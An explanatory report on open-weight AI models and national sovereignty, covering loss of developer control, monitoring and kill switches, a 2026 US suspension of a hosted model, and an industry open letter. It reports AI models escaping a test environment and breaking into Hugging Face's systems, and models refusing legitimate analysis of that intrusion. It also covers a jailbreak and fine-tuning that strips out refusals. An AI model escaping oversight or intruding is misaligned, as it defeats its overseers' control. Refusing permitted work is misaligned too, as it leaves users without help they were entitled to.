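# Open-Weight AI Models as Sovereignty Tools and as Security Risks: Local Control versus Central Monitoring

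## What open weights are and what a developer can no longer do after release

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Hosted models, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, stay on their providers' servers, and people use them over the internet. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them from the people who hold copies. Some governments, companies and researchers value this because no foreign company or government can switch the model off. Others see a security risk because nobody can take the model away from a person who uses it to do harm.

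Governments that want such independence usually call it AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to set its own rules for the AI it depends on and to keep that AI running. Few of them hope to build everything at home. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a 2026 memo drawing on a workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, suggests "AI agency" as a more practical name because most countries want the freedom to pursue their own interests in a market that the United States and China dominate.

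### What the weights are

To run a language model, software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each word or piece of a word (a "token") that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Anyone who has the weights, a program to do the arithmetic and a computer with enough memory can run the model.

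The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. When the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the weights, they came as 96 files totaling about 1,561 gigabytes. An open-weight release is just a set of files on a public website, and a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 would run the same way even if Moonshot no longer existed.

Anyone who has the files can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, can add abilities and can weaken the safeguards that the developer trained in. Some providers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning, but they decide what it can be used for, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes these services as more restrictive and more costly.

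### One request, two routes

Suppose a clerk in a national tax office uses a hosted model to summarize a taxpayer's letter. The clerk has to send the letter's text outside the office to the provider's servers, where the model processes it. The provider can refuse the request at this point. A separate screening program may block it, or the model may decline because it was trained to.

Refusals sometimes block legitimate work. In July 2026 a pair of OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most published weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like carrying one out. The staff then used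 a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped.

The provider can also keep a record. Anthropic introduced a rule in June 2026 to keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, even when customers reached the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic said that some misuse, such as espionage or an extortion campaign, shows up only when its screening software can examine many requests together. Its employees cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain cases, for example when the software flags one, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Business customers objected, and Anthropic dropped the rule in September, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Customers still have to ask what "zero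 retention" covers, because a provider that stores no prompts may keep metadata and other operational records.

If someone finds a flaw in the hosted model, the provider can fix it for every user by changing the model on its own servers. The provider can also close the tax office's account or retire the model. A government with authority over the provider can force such a step, as the United States did in June 2026 when it blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model.

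Now suppose the office has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's strongest open-weight model. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the commands to install vLLM, a free program for running models, start it, and send requests to an address on the same machine. The taxpayer's letter stays in the building, and Moonshot does not learn that the clerk asked anything. The model may still refuse a request because of its training, but the office decides whether to keep that behavior and whether to add its own filters. The office can also log every prompt under the clerk's name and lock a clerk out.

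When users run open weights themselves, a repair reaches them only if they install it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Moonshot offered it as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. An office running K3 that day kept running it until somebody there decided to switch. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, count this stability among the benefits of local hosting, since the user always gets the same version and depends on nobody outside. However, a flaw also stays in place until the operator fixes it.

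Solaiman and colleagues distinguish local hosting, on one's own hardware, from two intermediate arrangements: self-hosting, which also includes rented cloud machines, and managed hosting, where another organisation runs the model. A tax office that rents machines can lose access to them, but it can move the model files to another cloud. With managed hosting, the clerk's letter again goes to an outside company, not necessarily the developer, that can read, refuse or log it.

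### The powers a developer loses

Over the copies that other people run, publication costs the developer the powers in the left-hand column below. It keeps some weaker ones.

| Power lost over published copies | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| Seeing requests | See those sent to its own hosted version |
| Refusing requests and closing accounts | Train the model to refuse before release, knowing that others can undo the training |
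| Logging requests and comparing them for patterns | Ask hosting companies to watch for misuse and report it |
| Changing or repairing the model | Publish a better version and hope that people adopt it |
| Withdrawing the model | Take down the download page, and sue those who break the licence |

Safety work therefore has to come earlier. The provider of a hosted model can tighten its safeguards after seeing how people use it, but the developer of an open-weight model has to guess before release what other people will turn the model into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how, before releasing these open-weight models, the company fine-tuned the larger one for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking tasks to find out how capable an adversary could make it. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

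### Revoking access and monitoring use

A developer that releases a model's weights loses at least two kinds of control. It can no longer revoke access by taking the model away from somebody, or monitor use by observing what somebody does with it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* treats the two differently, and the distinction matters a good deal for what any policy can achieve.

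Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can never revoke the copies that others have downloaded. It can work with the websites that distribute the weights to stop new downloads, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* points out, but anyone who still has a copy can make more.

How much monitoring a developer loses after release depends on where the copies run. Companies that host models for others know which models their customers use, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. Few people own machines that can run the largest open-weight models, so such arrangements could cover many users. They would not cover the users who worry security officials most, those who can afford their own hardware and have a reason to avoid being watched.

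A provider can also have the power to end a customer's access without the power to review past use. If it has promised a business customer zero retention, it can still close the account, but it has no stored prompts to search for patterns.

When a model runs locally, the developer can no longer observe its use, and monitoring is left to the operator. Solaiman and colleagues write that locally hosted models are less monitorable, or not monitorable at all. This is right for outsiders, but a tax office that hosts its own model can monitor its clerks' use of it as closely as it likes. Little may be lost if the operator is a hospital with a competent security team, but if it is a criminal gang, the only people able to monitor the model are the ones misusing it.

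### Open source, and closed weights on a customer's machines

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, draws the usual distinction between open-weight and open-source models. Anyone can download and run open weights, while an open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can replicate and study it. Many people call open-weight models "open source", though most developers don't release enough to meet that definition. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi are open-weight, while OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, is open source. Some models fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, for which the company publishes much but not all of the training data.

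Full openness is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It describes one national model that meets a higher standard, for which a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code together. Data and code help outsiders find out what a model learned and build a similar one. A release is irrevocable once the weights are out, whether or not it includes data and code.

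A vendor can also install a closed model on a customer's own machines under contract. The customer's requests can then stay on site, much as they would with a downloaded open model, and the vendor may see none of them. But the vendor knows who holds each copy. It can forbid the customer to alter or share the model, and it can let the licence lapse or build in a technical lock. The customer gets privacy but still depends on the vendor for the right to keep using the model.

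### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Lambert's timeline of important releases begins in 2023, and most of its early entries come from Meta and the French company Mistral. All the entries since the start of 2025 are Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available hosted model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the hosted leader. An earlier Claude model had reached 337 points 93 days before. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grows daily until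 somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model. The figures exclude models that companies have built but not released.

Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, which suggests that public tests somewhat overstate open-weight models' performance. Open-weight models look weaker still in rankings from actual use. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave AI systems long tasks.

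Even so, the gap between open-weight and hosted models is much smaller than it was. Meta's Llama 2 scored about half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo, its hosted competitor in 2023, in a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Downloading the largest models costs nothing, but running them is expensive. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, and its files are slightly larger because some weights take more space. The model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised blocks of weights, for each token. Different tokens use different experts, so all of them must be in memory at once, as the chipmaker AMD (2026) explains in its guide to running K3.

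vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives the practical minimum as eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X, or else sixteen of Nvidia's smaller B200. Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 chips, according to 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), a Chinese article whose title compares the outlay to the price of two Rolls-Royce Phantoms. At about 400,000 yuan for each B200, the chips alone would come to 25.6 million yuan. The two figures probably answer different needs, since a machine that can just hold the model will not serve many people at once. Renting is easier to start with. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older Nvidia chips for $64 an hour, or roughly $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

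Smaller models need far less hardware. 字母榜 estimates that GLM-5.2 needs eight Nvidia H200 chips. Solaiman and colleagues note that even a personal computer can run an eight-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, meaning it was trained on R1's outputs.

A government may care as much about where the chips come from as about what they cost. Nvidia and AMD are American companies. Huawei has announced that its Chinese-designed systems can run K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), published the day after the release.

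## The case for local control: governments that fear being cut off

The argument for a government running a large AI model on its own machines is that this insures against being cut off. The company that hosts a model can end a foreign customer's access, and the company's home government can order it to, but nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on the customer's machines. Countries are coming to rely on AI as they do on their electricity grids, so the argument is that those that depend on it should keep a capable model that no outsider can switch off. Running a model locally often costs more than using a hosted one, and the local model will probably be some months behind the best.

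Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open-weight models are the easiest kind of AI for a government user to govern, even though they look like the hardest because the developer has given up control of them. A government that uses them no longer depends on a vendor's policies, finances or staff clearances. Grogan also writes that open models have caught up with the best hosted ones. Others have measured lags of several months, which contradicts this, but the argument about control doesn't depend on it.

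The case for local control does depend on AI being infrastructure, which politicians tend to treat as settled. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, ranked AI with electricity and the internet and warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it. The evidence for treating AI this way is weaker than such statements suggest. According to Birchall (2026), in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, and more than four-fifths of the EU's digital technology comes from abroad, though that share is for digital technology in general, not for AI.

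The argument also depends on a real risk that a foreign government would cut a country off. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) cites two earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. Neither case affected the ordinary customers of an allied country, but a US action in June 2026 did.

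### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June as the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and critical infrastructure. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, but used separate AI systems called classifiers to check for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or a suspected distillation attempt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The Miami Herald cited a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before the launch.

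On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department imposing an export control, a rule that limits the transfer of a technology to foreign countries or persons. Anthropic would need a licence before letting any foreign national use either of two models. The rule applied worldwide, and within the United States it covered anyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, including members of Anthropic's own staff.

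According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export, because no technology or source code is transferred.

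Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the same difficulty, because a person who prompts Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought the government did not yet have this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

Export law applies much more clearly to model weights than to hosted access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. However, the same regulations exempt software already in wide circulation, and weights on a public website would seem to qualify for this exemption more easily than a hosted model. If the US government wanted to keep an American open-weight model from foreigners, it would have to act before the developer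 published the weights.

### The security concern and the repair

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they got around its safeguards, and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. In the company's later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all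 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese open-weight model. If Anthropic's tests are right, the US government withdrew a hosted model over something that anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 could also do, and it cannot withdraw those copies by order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government has described its reasoning only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

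On 26 June Commerce relaxed the order to let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The public version, Fable 5, which has more safeguards, remained unavailable. On the same day OpenAI released its newest models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Commerce withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

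Between the two dates in June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks, so that governments and companies could agree on when one is serious enough to act on.

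Because Anthropic hosts Fable 5, the repair reached every user at once, as it would not have with published weights.

### Reactions in Europe

The European Commission shared American concerns about the new models but objected to how the United States responded. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (Foo and Bayer, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk.

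Others were angrier. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned the decision in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026) and called for faster investment in research and computing. In *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the same parliament, said the "kill switch" showed that tech sovereignty "was never abstract".

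G7 leaders met in France that week. President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, but said it was good that American officials recognised how dangerous the most advanced models could be (Newsday, 2026). He asked the United States not to keep such models to itself and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also explored a deal to give trusted European partners access.

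Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). The French AI and Digital Council doubts that hosting in Europe would be enough. It writes that having the data and computers on French soil might give France some leverage in negotiations, but would not stop the US government from shutting off an American service, because the provider would still be an American company under American law.

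On 3 June the Commission had already proposed a sovereignty package that aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, with an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade. It has not confirmed who will pay, and Nolan reports that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would include a strong sovereignty requirement. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, preferred smaller and more efficient models to a race with the Americans.

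Most European politicians wanted European models, European computers or better terms from Washington, and few of these proposals were about open weights. In India, by contrast, the shutdown led to calls to embrace open-source models and to proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

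The European response is a fair challenge to the case for open weights, because a closed model that a French company built and hosted in France would also be beyond the reach of a letter like the one Anthropic received. But models from Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, trail the American ones, and building a rival would take years and a lot of money, whereas a government can download open weights right away.

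### How much the episode proves

The suspension in June did little damage. It lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days before it, so few organisations can have come to depend on the model. Hospitals, companies and researchers did suddenly lose access, as the British member of parliament Al Carns said, but whatever they had been using before Fable 5's release still worked. The main exceptions were probably products that switch to the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned clients that sales platforms and programming tools might be calling Fable 5 in the background.

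Open weights would not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic never published the model's weights. A government that relied on downloaded models would have lost nothing on 12 June, but only because it would not have had Fable 5 in the first place. Anthropic's customers fell back on Opus 4.8, which was probably better than anything they could have downloaded at the time. A local copy protects a country against the worse case of losing every good hosted model for months, which the United States has not done to an ally.

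The episode is stronger evidence that Washington has this power. European officials' worries about an American kill switch were speculative until June, when Washington used one against allies without notice and the company complied within hours. The legal basis was disputed, but that did little to help customers, since the lawsuit came 11 days after the models went off. There is also little reason to think the power is limited to Fable 5. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company offering AI-driven cloud products. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the government's voluntary process for new models.

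The United States has reasons for restraint. Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if they suddenly switched off access. Rozenshtein thought that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. These are good reasons to expect that any cut-off of a friendly country will be short. They are weaker reasons in a serious dispute, which is what governments want local control to protect them against.

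Many businesses have decided against local control because of its cost. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43% said that cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when choosing where to run AI. Marc Warner, who heads the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that most executives he speaks to still have the same priorities. Warner regards sovereignty as a matter of degree and advises companies to reduce their critical dependencies first. A government might apply this advice by keeping a local model for services that must never stop and using hosted models for the rest, which would cost much less than moving everything onto its own machines.

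### The same switch as a safety measure

People who worry about dangerous AI want governments to have a power much like the one that alarmed Europe. Anthropic protested against the order, but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. A month later, Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed an industry letter on open weights, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026).

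In July, after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, two members of Congress from opposite parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). An article on the website of one of them, Congressman Ted Lieu, points out that a human who did the same would have committed a felony (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026).

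From this perspective, the June suspension seems to have worked fairly well. The government learned of a weakness and stopped the model, Anthropic repaired the safeguards, and users got the model back in under three weeks. If the weakness was as trivial as Anthropic says, the government overreacted, but a government that can act before it has all the facts will sometimes act on a false alarm. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the government could not have stopped people from using the model.

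An American law with clear standards, advance notice and a right of appeal would meet some of the European complaints. It would make an arbitrary or vindictive cut-off less likely, and could treat allies differently from adversaries. But Finland could still lose access to its provider after a fair procedure in which no Finn had any say, and safety advocates have not answered this part of the sovereignty argument.

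### A government against its own supplier

The US government has itself objected to depending on Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to agree that it could use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused these terms, seeking exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop using its models and barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

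Grogan identifies two statutes behind the designation, one on defence supply chains (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and one on the security of federal information technology (41 U.S.C. § 1323). Anthropic challenged the designation in court on 9 March and was still fighting it in June. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious but found the June export order at least legally plausible. Some observers saw the export order as further punishment in the same dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that reading by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

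The dispute was about the vendor's usage policy, the rules on what customers may not do with a model. The two exceptions would have protected people who had no part in the contract, such as citizens whose messages an agency might want to read. The law also protects them, but a promise to stay within the law gives them only the protection the law provides at the time. The government that wants to use the model has much influence over how that law is written and interpreted.

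In the Pentagon's view, the exceptions let a private company decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Even an official with no interest in mass surveillance could object, because a supplier that forbids two uses today could try to forbid a third when the contract is renewed. Different wording probably could not have solved this, because the exceptions could protect citizens only by restricting the government. Foreign governments face the same kind of policy when they use a hosted model, and most have far less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

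A government can try to solve this in the contract. A term that allows any lawful purpose prevents the supplier from restricting lawful uses, and if the right of use is also irrevocable, the supplier cannot lawfully end it over a later disagreement. How well these terms protect the government depends on who holds the weights. If the model stays on the supplier's servers, the government could sue to enforce the contract, but it still needs the supplier to keep the machines running, and the model may still refuse requests it was trained to refuse. If the supplier delivers the weights, the government can keep the model running without the supplier's help.

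Such a promise is also worth more to the US government than to the Austrian government, because American courts can hold an American company to its contract with the US government. An Austrian ministry with an irrevocable right to use Fable 5 would still have lost access to the model on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the export order regardless of its contracts. The ministry might have had a claim for damages.

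A government that has a model's weights can keep the model for as long as it likes and train away refusals that get in its way, without negotiating with the developer. The developer can ban mass surveillance in the licence, but to enforce the ban it would have to find out about a breach and then sue a state.

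## The case for local control: companies, researchers and citizens

Companies, researchers and private citizens also depend on whoever hosts their AI, and few can bargain over the terms. A provider can change a model, retire it or refuse a request, and the customer can only accept this or leave. Supporters of open weights say a downloaded copy protects people against all three. Some also want protection from their own governments, which puts them at odds with officials who like open weights for making the country independent.

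### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded the letter, and interprets it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open-weight models. Concern about a ban was reasonable, since Mozilla reports that Washington debated one that summer before deciding against it.

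The signatories cite open-source software as their precedent, which supports most of the internet and many US military systems. They want AI to spread through the economy in the same way, with businesses using cheap specialised models for most tasks and the most powerful models only when necessary.

Their claim about customer control is the easiest to accept. A company that builds its work around one provider's model can become locked in, and may lose that work when the provider changes course. With open weights, the company can keep its data, adapt the model to its needs and run it wherever it likes. A manufacturer that fine-tunes Kimi K3 on its repair manuals can keep the result permanently. It no longer depends on the model's developer, though it still depends on Nvidia for chips.

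The signatories also argue that open weights increase competition among developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Any cloud company with enough hardware can offer the same published model, so customers can choose among providers. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that companies should persuade customers that a premium product is worth the price rather than ask the government to keep open models out of the American market.

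If this kind of competition lets rivals sell a model for little more than it costs to run, the company that paid to train it needs some other reason to publish the next one. An irrevocable release protects customers who already have a copy, but it doesn't oblige anyone to release a successor.

On safety, the signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". A breach or a bad decision at one company can affect everyone who uses its model, as Anthropic's customers had learned in June. This is a good argument for having several providers, and open weights are one way to get them. But if thousands of companies run copies of the same open-weight model, all the copies have the same flaws, and nobody can repair them all at once.

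### What outsiders can inspect

The signatories write that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas published weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives an example in *Open vs. Closed*. Users of DeepSeek's models soon found that the models censored subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The search company Perplexity then fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 to remove the censorship. Stanley argues that nobody outside the company could make such a repair to a closed model.

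He is careful not to overstate what Perplexity achieved. A developer can train a model not to discuss material it has learned, and further training may undo that. But if the developer removed the material before training, the model never learned it, and the gap is harder to find and fill. To check for such gaps, outsiders would need the training data, which most open-weight developers don't publish.

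The comparison with open-source software is weaker than the letter suggests. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights that way. Outsiders can also find many flaws without the weights, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Access to the weights allows more thorough tests and lets researchers study what happens inside the model, but it also lets people train away the model's refusals.

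### The admission, and parity for defenders

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once released, they write, the weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. So both sides agree that release is irrevocable but disagree about what follows from that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later with warnings about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but denied that his company had ever called for a ban.

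The signatories answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks. Attackers' use of AI doesn't establish this on its own, because a release gives the same model to both sides. The argument depends on whether defenders gain more from the release than attackers do, which is a question of evidence. The signatories also ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" without saying when a restriction would stop being premature. A reader could accept every claim in the letter and still think some future model would be too dangerous to publish.

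The letter also defends distillation as an ordinary way of improving models, which was the only part Willison found surprising. The signatories accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a problem, but they want narrow laws against it rather than sweeping limits on distillation.

### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

The first 25 names on *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, along with non-profits such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. A later version includes Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX. Microsoft closed the list at more than 270 names.

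Many of the signatories would make money from the policy they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips, while companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold. If open-weight models make AI a commodity, those companies' profit margins will probably shrink.

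When the letter first came out, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain the most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Commercial interest therefore doesn't fully explain who signed, though the two companies gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model. Amazon had interests on both sides, since it invests in Anthropic and rents out the computing power that open-weight models need.

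Nvidia's position became stronger in September, when it announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. In the announcement, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says he coauthored the letter. He also promises that the site will stay open to every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it.

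Even if Nvidia keeps the promise, the purchase is in tension with the letter's warning against leaving critical technology to a few providers. If the policy changed, people would still have the copies they had downloaded, and other websites could host the same files. But a chip company will own the website where most people now look for new models.

None of this shows that the letter is wrong. Civil liberties groups that don't sell chips make several of the same arguments, as do many people who run models at home.

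### What people who run local models say

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and modify open-weight models on their own machines. The researchers, all at the University of Texas at Austin, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025. That was far too much to read, so they used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, picked the 23 that bore on their questions and selected heavily discussed posts from each. They also drew on posts that fitted no topic. One researcher then labelled the themes in 134 posts and 2,270 comments, and the team met regularly to discuss the labels. (Another passage of the paper gives the number of posts as 124.)

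Members cited reliability as a reason to leave hosted models. One complained that ChatGPT's updates had broken their workflows "countless times", so that previously working prompts gave wrong results or none. Another got wildly different answers to the same prompt from the same hosted model. A local model's answers can also vary, but the model won't change until its owner replaces it.

For privacy reasons, one member didn't want to send code and documents to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". Others had professional reasons. One used a language model to help therapy patients talk through their problems and needed to keep the conversations on site. Another found it easier to run a model locally than to negotiate the contract that American health privacy law requires outside providers to sign.

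Members also objected to refusals, calling the safety filters of hosted models paternalistic. One compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". For uses ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play, many preferred "uncensored" versions, which other users had fine-tuned to refuse less.

Some forum members complained that local models were difficult to install and performed worse, especially in languages other than English and Chinese. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. But another estimated that a new laptop would have to run a small model non-stop for six years to repay its price. Some people used both local and hosted models, keeping sensitive work on their own machines and sending everything else to ChatGPT.

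The counts in the paper's appendix suggest that people talked more about building things than about independence. The researcher applied the label for tinkering 284 times, privacy 129 times, reliability 24 times and vendor lock-in 12 times. These numbers depend on which posts the team selected, and people don't always write most about what matters most to them. Still, the forum's users, who had chosen local models, said little about the worry that the letter's signatories attribute to businesses.

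#### The members' view of safety

Many members were hostile to AI regulation. They saw "safety" as a pretext for large companies to keep competitors out, and objected to SB-1047, a California bill whose shutdown requirement would not have worked for models anyone could copy. Some thought companies published weights partly to defeat future laws, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once a model is in circulation. Members also argued that bad actors would exist with or without open models, and that closing trusted download sites would push people towards possibly malicious files from unknown sources.

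Lee and colleagues conclude that their findings complicate the usual academic discussion of open-model safety. Academic papers treat irrevocable release and removable safeguards as dangers, but these users sought out both and regarded them as benefits. According to the paper, they did so because they rejected paternalistic control. The paper recommends that regulators consider how people deploy a model as well as how much computing went into training it, so that they do not end local use "without meaningfully reducing risk".

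The study supports the first part of this conclusion well. It shows that an adult novelist can see a refusal as a defect when the developer counts it as a safeguard. But the researchers didn't measure how much harm open models cause or how much a restriction would prevent, so the study cannot show that restrictions would do little for safety. Horror writers and malware writers might both ask for a model that never refuses.

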